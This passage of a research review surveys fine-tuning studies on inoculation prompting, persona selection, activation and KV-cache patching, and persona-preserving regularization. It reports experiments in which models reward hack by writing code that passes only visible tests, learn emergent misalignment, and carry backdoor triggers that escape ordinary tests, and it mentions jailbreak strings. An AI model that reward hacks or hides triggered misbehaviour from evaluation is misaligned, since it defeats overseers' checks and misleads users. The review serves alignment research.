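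Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization accounts for part of inoculation's benefit, but that when inoculation works well, it mostly works as intended. Their experiments used fairly weak models and only one run per condition. Irrelevant prompts also did poorly in the original papers. In Tan and colleagues' tests, neither a meaningless string nor a neutral description of a coding assistant protected GPT-4.1. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much less well than real inoculation prompts.

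Wichers and colleagues also estimated k directly in GPT-4.1 mini, using harmless traits such as brevity and playfulness. In most of 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, so what the model learned under one prompt carried over almost fully to another, and conditionalization was weak. But these traits are mild changes of style, and the result may not hold for insecure code or a Nazi persona.

#### Explanations outside the prompt

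An explanation that protects a model from misalignment when it is in the prompt may not do so when it is trained into the weights. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents to believe that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief even under adversarial prompting and in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to reward hack. An inoculation prompt with the same message did protect against this.

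This counts against a simple version of the explanation account, in which the model only needs to regard the behaviour as acceptable, but it is less of a problem for Wichers and colleagues' version. A model can believe that cheating is acceptable without cheating more often, and it would then have just as much left to learn from training.

Riché and colleagues test that version more directly with inoculation adapters. They first train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach it to the model and keep it fixed while the model learns from the mixed data, then remove it. The behaviour is already present during training, as with a prompt, but there is no text that a user could later restore.

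The simplest kind of adapter left no new triggers in three experiments where inoculation prompts had left several. An adapter with random weights gave no protection, and one trained for an unrelated behaviour gave some, but clearly less than one trained for the unwanted behaviour. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from making the unwanted behaviour likely during training, though a fixed but irrelevant feature can contribute a little.

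Despite this result, the model may have learned the behaviour but show it only when the adapter is attached. No prompt can reattach the adapter, which is still an advantage for a developer, though the simplest adapters preserved less of the desired behaviour than inoculation prompts did.

The experiments support both explanations. Irrelevant prompts can protect a model by conditionalization alone, but the results with the model's own answers and with adapters suggest that eliciting the behaviour adds further protection. How much each contributes seems to depend on the model, the data and the exact prompt.

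### Harmless data can strengthen a trigger

Many developers would inoculate only the harmful examples and leave the rest of the data unchanged. Clarke and colleagues found that this can make the inoculation prompt a stronger trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples and varied how many showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt. The rest were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

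When all the examples showed reward hacking, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, slightly more than the original model's 4.3%. When only 20% did, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%, but under the assistant prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as for the original model. Clarke and colleagues took each run's highest rate during training, so a model at the end of training might give misaligned answers somewhat less often.

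The effect was much larger for a harmless trait. A model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

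Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the undiluted data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait. It tends to link the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversations. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the trigger. The model predicts that the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

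L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples, no clean data, and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of exactly the same task raises L to 76%, but if the clean examples are unrelated to the task, it stays at 3%.

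The reward-hacking experiment broadly followed this pattern. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the honest answers with general instructions from Alpaca, the rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 15.7% to 9.7%. When they used school maths problems instead, it was 6.0%, no higher than with no clean data. However, the theory doesn't explain why one model trained without clean data still learned to answer in German when given enough poisoned examples.

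Clean data had a different effect in Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures. Harmful examples alone already caused broad misalignment, and adding clean data mainly restricted it to certain contexts. But on some questions, their models also misbehaved most at an intermediate share of insecure code. In both studies, the models seem to have learned when to misbehave from the contrast between harmful and harmless examples.

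#### Choosing prompts for the clean examples

A developer can use this contrast deliberately. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5% of the data, all examples without the unwanted behaviour, and gave them varied ordinary prompts. They repeated this set until it made up a quarter of the training examples, and inoculated all the others. In all six experiments, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it than when they inoculated every example. Broader misalignment also fell in all three experiments with harmful advice.

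The method depends on keeping harmful examples out of the clean group. When some were mislabelled as clean, the unwanted behaviour became much more common under ordinary prompts. Mistakenly inoculating some clean examples did much less damage.

When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the harmful answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the unwanted behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion, though a substantial amount remained even when half were replaced. These clean answers came with the prompt, so the training data showed that bad behaviour didn't always follow it. Gautam and colleagues used the same principle when they trained inoculated models to answer well with the inoculation prompt restored. By contrast, Clarke and colleagues had added clean answers without the trigger, which strengthened it.

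## Where trained dispositions reside

OpenAI rewarded a model for using creature words under one system prompt, and the habit spread to conversations without that prompt. After inoculation prompting, by contrast, bad behaviour often appears only under prompts like the one used in training. Three accounts of what changes during training might explain the difference, and each leads to different predictions about overriding a disposition.

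According to the persona selection model, a language model learns many characters in pre-training, and post-training selects among them. A prompt should then override a disposition by giving evidence for another character, and that character's other traits should appear too. On the thin-layer view, fine-tuning leaves the model's earlier abilities intact and adds a small change that redirects them. An old behaviour should then return in full whenever an input fails to activate that change, even if the input gives no evidence about character. The persona hierarchy model distinguishes a default character, which influences behaviour under every prompt, from local characters that belong to particular prompts. A new habit should persist under other prompts if training changes the default character, but should disappear when the prompt is absent if training changes only a local one.

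These accounts are compatible. A thin layer could be what selects the character, for instance.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the premise that predicting text well requires modelling the people in it. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model needs some idea of what each wants and knows. Pre-training therefore teaches the model a distribution over characters. Each post-training example, with an input x and an answer y, then shifts weight towards characters who would answer x with y and away from those who wouldn't.

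The persona selection model applies the Bayesian account to characters. In its formal statement, training leaves a distribution over possible Assistant characters, and the context narrows it further. A long series of harmful demonstrations can defeat safety training because it is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with every request.

Some of the support comes from studies of the networks' internals. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and others, who found that training data, system prompts and demonstrations all shift the same internal directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in pre-training still steer the model after post-training. These directions would be unlikely to keep working if post-training had built the character from scratch, although a direction that can steer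 a model isn't necessarily one the model normally uses.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the account is complete. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a user's message in which a coin flip decides the model's next task, with heads leading to a dice problem and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pre-trained model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. Merely predicting users' messages would not explain this preference. One explanation the post offers is persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, including other people's lines.

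A commenter on the LessWrong post about the persona selection model objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. If training on insecure code had left models well behaved, its supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the experiments' code had been inserted for no apparent reason, which suggests malice. The author also cited a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then claimed that the United States has 38 states. The commenter found that case harder to explain away, but still thought that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth much more.

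### Prompting for one trait and getting another

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction of this kind with three invented characters, each with two traits. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, mixed with an equal amount of web text. After this training alone, the rates of both traits were at or near 0%.

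They then wrote system prompts that asked for the first trait without mentioning the second. The table shows how often the second trait appeared under three wordings of each prompt.

| Character | Trait in the prompt | Second trait | With the documents | Without the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 73%, 45%, 51% | 0% |
| Quanquer | Interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer the world | 58%, 62%, 21% | 0% |
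| Ducky | Talks like a rubber duck | Tells users to give up a friend | 38%, 37%, 59% | 0% |

An operator who asks for a harmless manner can therefore also get a harmful one. Fine-tuning on the first trait similarly brought out the second in 49% to 93% of answers. Fine-tuning on a close alternative, such as a love of eagles or an interest in chemistry, brought out the second trait in at most 10%. Training and prompting both seem to have selected the character, as Marks and colleagues would expect.

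Links can also form a chain. In another experiment, Hahm and colleagues added documents that linked two behaviours, discouraging friendships and recommending whisky as a present for classmates. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky 64% of the time, although no document had described that style and the whisky recommendation together.

However, the documents made these links more explicit than ordinary pre-training data usually does. The instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents described the two preferences as a marker of the character, and added that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The model may therefore have learned a rule connecting the preferences instead of inferring a personality.

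The links also didn't always hold in reverse. Fine-tuning the model to discourage friendships never produced the rubber-duck style. Hahm and colleagues suggest that training on answers written in an ordinary voice may have discouraged that style. In Bayesian terms, each answer was evidence for Ducky's tendency to discourage friendships and against its rubber-duck style.

### A thin layer over old abilities

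Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. In one experiment, they pre-trained a model to count certain letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

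Fine-tuning appears to have taught the model a small addition to its existing computation, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. The clearest cases were models that had rarely counted b's in pre-training and were fine-tuned with a low learning rate. Higher learning rates could change the underlying computation too.

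Jain and colleagues also tested models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. Before the further training, 12% of stories from two of the fine-tuned versions had a twist, the same share as from a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of the further training, the share was 56% and 44% in the two versions and 31% in the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% and 81%, against 44% in the control. The ability to write twists had evidently survived the fine-tuning. But nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the researchers may have judged only about 16 stories at each step.

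Safety training also seems to change the weights only slightly. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that it slightly changes the feed-forward layers so that they largely cancel the activations of unsafe requests. Jailbreaks succeeded because their activations resembled those of safe requests. Most of the analysis used synthetic data, with supporting checks on Llama models.

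The thin-layer view explains one kind of override better than character selection does. In 2023, Zou and others found meaningless strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests. Such a string gives the model little evidence that the Assistant is a criminal. Marks and colleagues treat these strings as exploiting bugs that distort the model's portrayal of the Assistant. On the thin-layer view, the string only has to make the part of the network that safety training changed classify the request as safe.

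The thin-layer view is less useful for explaining why some habits spread to new prompts and others don't. A wrapper's small size doesn't determine whether it is active in every conversation or only after one particular sentence.

### A shared default or a local character

Zhao and colleagues proposed the persona hierarchy model after their experiment on accepting harmful requests, in which opposite prompts only partly reversed Qwen3-4B's default behaviour. To find out which habits spread, they fine-tuned 120 models, training each of four habits under 15 system prompts in both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", descriptions of an angel and a homunculus, and a string of random tokens.

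They tested every model under its own training prompt and under others, leaving out prompts that explicitly asked for the habit. If B is the rate of the habit under a given prompt, then

narrowness = B(training prompt) − average B(other prompts)

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under the others has a narrowness of 50 points. A value near zero means the habit appears about as often under the other prompts as under the training prompt.

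To measure persona distance, Zhao and colleagues placed each system prompt before 10,000 web texts and averaged the model's activations at the last input token. They did the same with the default template, to which they added no system prompt. The distance between the two averages, μ(prompt) and μ(default), is

1 − cos(μ(prompt), μ(default))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them, so the distance is zero if they point the same way. They averaged this over a band of middle layers and measured it before fine-tuning.

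Habits trained under prompts farther from the default were generally narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four habits, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Rank correlations, which depend less on extreme values, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. The paper's abstract describes the relationship as a correlation with similarity, which reverses the finding.

The 120 models provide less evidence than 120 independent observations would. Persona distance depends only on the prompt and the original model, so each original model contributes about 15 distances, which recur across the four habits. An unusual prompt is also likely to be far from the other test prompts as well as from the default. If habits just spread to prompts that resemble the training prompt, the same correlation could appear without any shared default character. Researchers could separate the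 two explanations by choosing training prompts that are equally far from the default but at different distances from the test prompts.

#### Changing the distance

Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model by training it first on one habit with no system prompt, then on the same or another habit under a different prompt. Averaged over three prompts, the first stage made the second habit less narrow in every pairing. When both stages taught the same habit, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 for goblins and from 51.0 to 5.8 for reward hacking.

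Much of this breadth was left over from the first stage, which alone produced reward hacking in 64.5% of answers under other prompts. The second stage raised that to only 71.0%. The goblin result is more informative, because training under the second prompt alone produced goblins in just 0.4% of answers under other prompts, but the same training raised the rate from 46.4% to 68.0% in a model that had been through the first stage. When the two stages trained different habits, the second habit could not be left over from the first stage, and the effect was smaller but still clear in some cases. For example, training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4.

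In the first stage of the most direct test, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a playful-mentor prompt exactly as it would without that prompt, so this stage taught no new habit. As controls, they trained it to imitate its answers under other prompts. The table shows how far the model's behaviour under the mentor prompt was from its default after the first stage, and how narrow the habits later trained under that prompt were.

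| First stage | Distance | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

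Imitating the default broadened all three habits the most, which is good evidence that a prompt's relation to the default matters. Other factors must matter too, because the goblin habit stayed narrow even though the distance from the default had almost vanished. The first stage also taught the model to disregard the mentor prompt, so later training under that prompt was close to training with no system prompt. Habits learned that way might spread because the default character is shared, or because every test prompt still resembles the default in some respects.

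### What patching finds

Researchers use activation patching to find the parts of a computation that produce a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model and the original on the same input. At one layer and a chosen set of tokens, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, then let the fine-tuned model continue. If the behaviour became rarer, the replaced activations had helped produce it.

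They compared two sets of tokens: the system prompt plus the marker that opens the user's turn, and the assistant header, which opens the assistant's turn and is the same in every conversation. Narrow habits depended more on the system-prompt positions, while habits that spread depended more on the header. In a model that had learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the header at layer 16 cut the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

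Zhao and colleagues suggest that the header may carry the influence of the default character, and the system prompt the influence of local characters. The header's tokens never change, but their activations do, because the model can use all the preceding text when it processes them. Patching the header may therefore remove some influence that came from the system prompt.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged far more of the computation at once. As a transformer reads a text, its attention layers store a key and a value for every token in the KV cache, which later tokens use to draw on earlier ones. Loos and Eberle had the original model write answers using a fine-tuned copy's cache, and the fine-tuned copy write answers using the original's. They did this for 12 tasks and three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes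 the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

Simple conventions, such as always answering in German, generally transferred to the original model when it used a fine-tuned copy's cache. Misalignment and sycophancy also transferred substantially. After training on bad medical advice, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original gave none. When the original used the copy's cache for both the prompt and the answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. Abilities such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly did not transfer. Fine-tuned models lost most of their conventions and dispositions when they used the original's cache.

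The effect was concentrated at a few tokens of the system prompt and the chat template, and for dispositions especially at the last token before the answer. These tokens were identical in every training example. This could help explain why changing the template so often weakens what fine-tuning taught, as in the experiments on safety prompts. Loos and Eberle compare the fine-tuning to learned steering that changes the model's representation of the prompt and so activates behaviour the original model could already produce. They also cite the piggyback hypothesis of Zhao and others, that emergent misalignment can spread through the KV cache to questions outside the subject of the training data.

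The result depends partly on how the model was fine-tuned. Fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on their own cache when training used a higher learning rate or changed all the weights.

### Preserving the default character

If habits spread through a shared default character, keeping that character unchanged should contain them. Persona-preserving regularization (PPR), which Zhao and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty for this to the training loss. For an input x and a training answer y, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is

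−ln P(y | training prompt, x) + KL(P₀ ‖ P)

P is the model in training and P₀ a frozen copy from before training. The second term compares their answers to x under the default template:

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = Σ P₀(answer) × ln[P₀(answer) / P(answer)]

The sum is over possible answers, and it is zero when the two models respond identically and grows as they diverge. The first term trains the habit under the training prompt, and the second penalizes changes in the model's responses when that prompt is absent.

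Zhao and colleagues tested this with two habits trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Habits trained under this prompt normally spread widely. The table shows how often each habit appeared.

| Model and habit | Training prompt, ordinary | Other prompts, ordinary | Training prompt, PPR | Other prompts, PPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
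| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only to the default template, but the habits also became much rarer under prompts that had no part in training, as we would expect if prompts share a default. The drop could also come from a contrast between training examples. Zhao and colleagues got about the same results by mixing in the original model's own answers under the default template, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of this kind can strengthen a trigger by showing the model when not to misbehave. PPR may work the same way, with the training prompt as the trigger.

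In supervised fine-tuning, PPR confines a habit to certain prompts but doesn't remove it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice with one of four triggers in the system prompt, such as a date in 2031. Ordinary training produced weak backdoors, since the models still gave misaligned answers 28% to 49% of the time without the trigger. PPR reduced that rate to between 2% and 5%, but the rate with the trigger stayed at about 60%. A developer who used PPR on harmful data could therefore end up with a model that passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when the system prompt contains the trigger.

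#### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reversed the direction of the comparison and gave it a small weight w, usually 0.05:

RL loss + w × KL(P ‖ P₀)

The model in training now writes the answers for the comparison, again under the default template. The penalty is large when it gives answers that the original model would rarely have given, such as those that use a newly discovered exploit.

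They used the programming problems on which Qwen3-4B had learned to cheat despite being told not to. They compared PPR with ordinary training, inoculation prompting, and a standard penalty that keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt itself. Accuracy is averaged over four test prompts, calculated from their results.

| Training | Correct | Cheating, lowest to highest by prompt |
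|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| Standard penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3% to 45.1% |
| PPR | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

In reinforcement learning, PPR almost eliminated the cheating even under the training prompt, although it had left habits intact under that prompt in supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest the results differ because supervised fine-tuning shows the model the habit in every example, whereas in reinforcement learning the penalty can keep the exploit too rare to be reinforced. The penalty applied to answers under the default template but also kept cheating rare under the programmer prompt, so the two contexts must share something.

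The drop in cheating is far too large to be due to chance. But accuracy was only about four points higher than with the standard penalty, based on three runs on 150 problems, and accuracy under a single prompt often varied by several points between runs. The experiment also involved only one exploit, which the original model almost never used.

### From override to location

A model's behaviour is a function of its weights and its context, and the weights contain the whole mapping from context to behaviour. How easily a prompt reverses a disposition therefore doesn't show whether the disposition resides outside the weights or deep inside them. When a safety prompt makes a fine-tuned model refuse again, the same weights produce both that refusal and the compliance seen without the prompt.

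In an experiment by Hahm and colleagues, a model trained on documents about Quanquer never expressed a wish to conquer the world in ordinary tests, and neither did the original model. A prompt about quantum mechanics then brought out that wish in the trained model but not in the original. Both models received the same prompt, so the disposition was in the trained model's weights, even though no test without the prompt had detected it.

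A behaviour's resistance to a prompt is equally poor evidence of where it resides in the model. Qwen3-4B's cheating may have persisted under the prohibition because the habit was strong, or because the prohibition had little effect on this kind of cheating to begin with. Neither explanation requires the habit to occupy more weights, or deeper layers, than a habit that a prompt can override.

Where a disposition resides can mean several things, and each needs its own kind of experiment. Testing many prompts shows which contexts bring out the disposition. Activation patching shows which tokens and layers carry its effect. Researchers have to intervene on the weights to find which ones training changed to produce the disposition.

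Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, point out that a component can look important in activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from elsewhere, even if training stored little in that component's own weights. Their method copies the weights of a single component from a fine-tuned model into the original and calculates

(F(original with new component) − F(original)) / (F(fine-tuned) − F(original))

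F measures how closely the model's internal state matches the one that instructions normally produce in the fine-tuned model. An F of 1 means the component's weights alone account for the whole difference. Applied to instruction following, the method identified components in early layers as likely sources. Attention heads in the middle layers collected and routed the signal, and later components turned it into output. Sun and colleagues studied instruction following in general, so a refusal habit or a persona may be distributed differently across layers.

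The same caution applies to results from the KV cache. When Loos and Eberle say a behaviour is in the cache, they mean that fine-tuning has its effect mainly while the model reads the prompt. The fine-tuned weights still computed that cache, and the original weights can produce the behaviour from it only because they already had the ability.

Patching can reveal differences between models that behavioural tests can't. Two models may show a habit equally often under their training prompts but depend on different tokens, and Zhao and colleagues found that this difference correlates with how far the habit spreads. Because patching intervenes on the model, it also shows that particular activations contribute to a habit. However, replacing activations can put a network into a state that neither model would reach by itself, and a patch at one layer usually removes only part of the effect.

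Zhao and colleagues' correlations come from models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and broader questions remain open. They present persona distance as a way to rank training prompts by how far a habit is likely to spread, not as an estimate of how often it will appear elsewhere. They trained small LoRA adapters for a single pass through the data, whereas a commercial model goes through many stages of post-training that can change all its weights. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling up post-training will make models less similar to their pre-trained versions, which could weaken the case for selection. Zhao and colleagues also used only fixed system prompts as contexts, so they don't know whether distance from the default matters in the same way when a context builds up over many turns of conversation.
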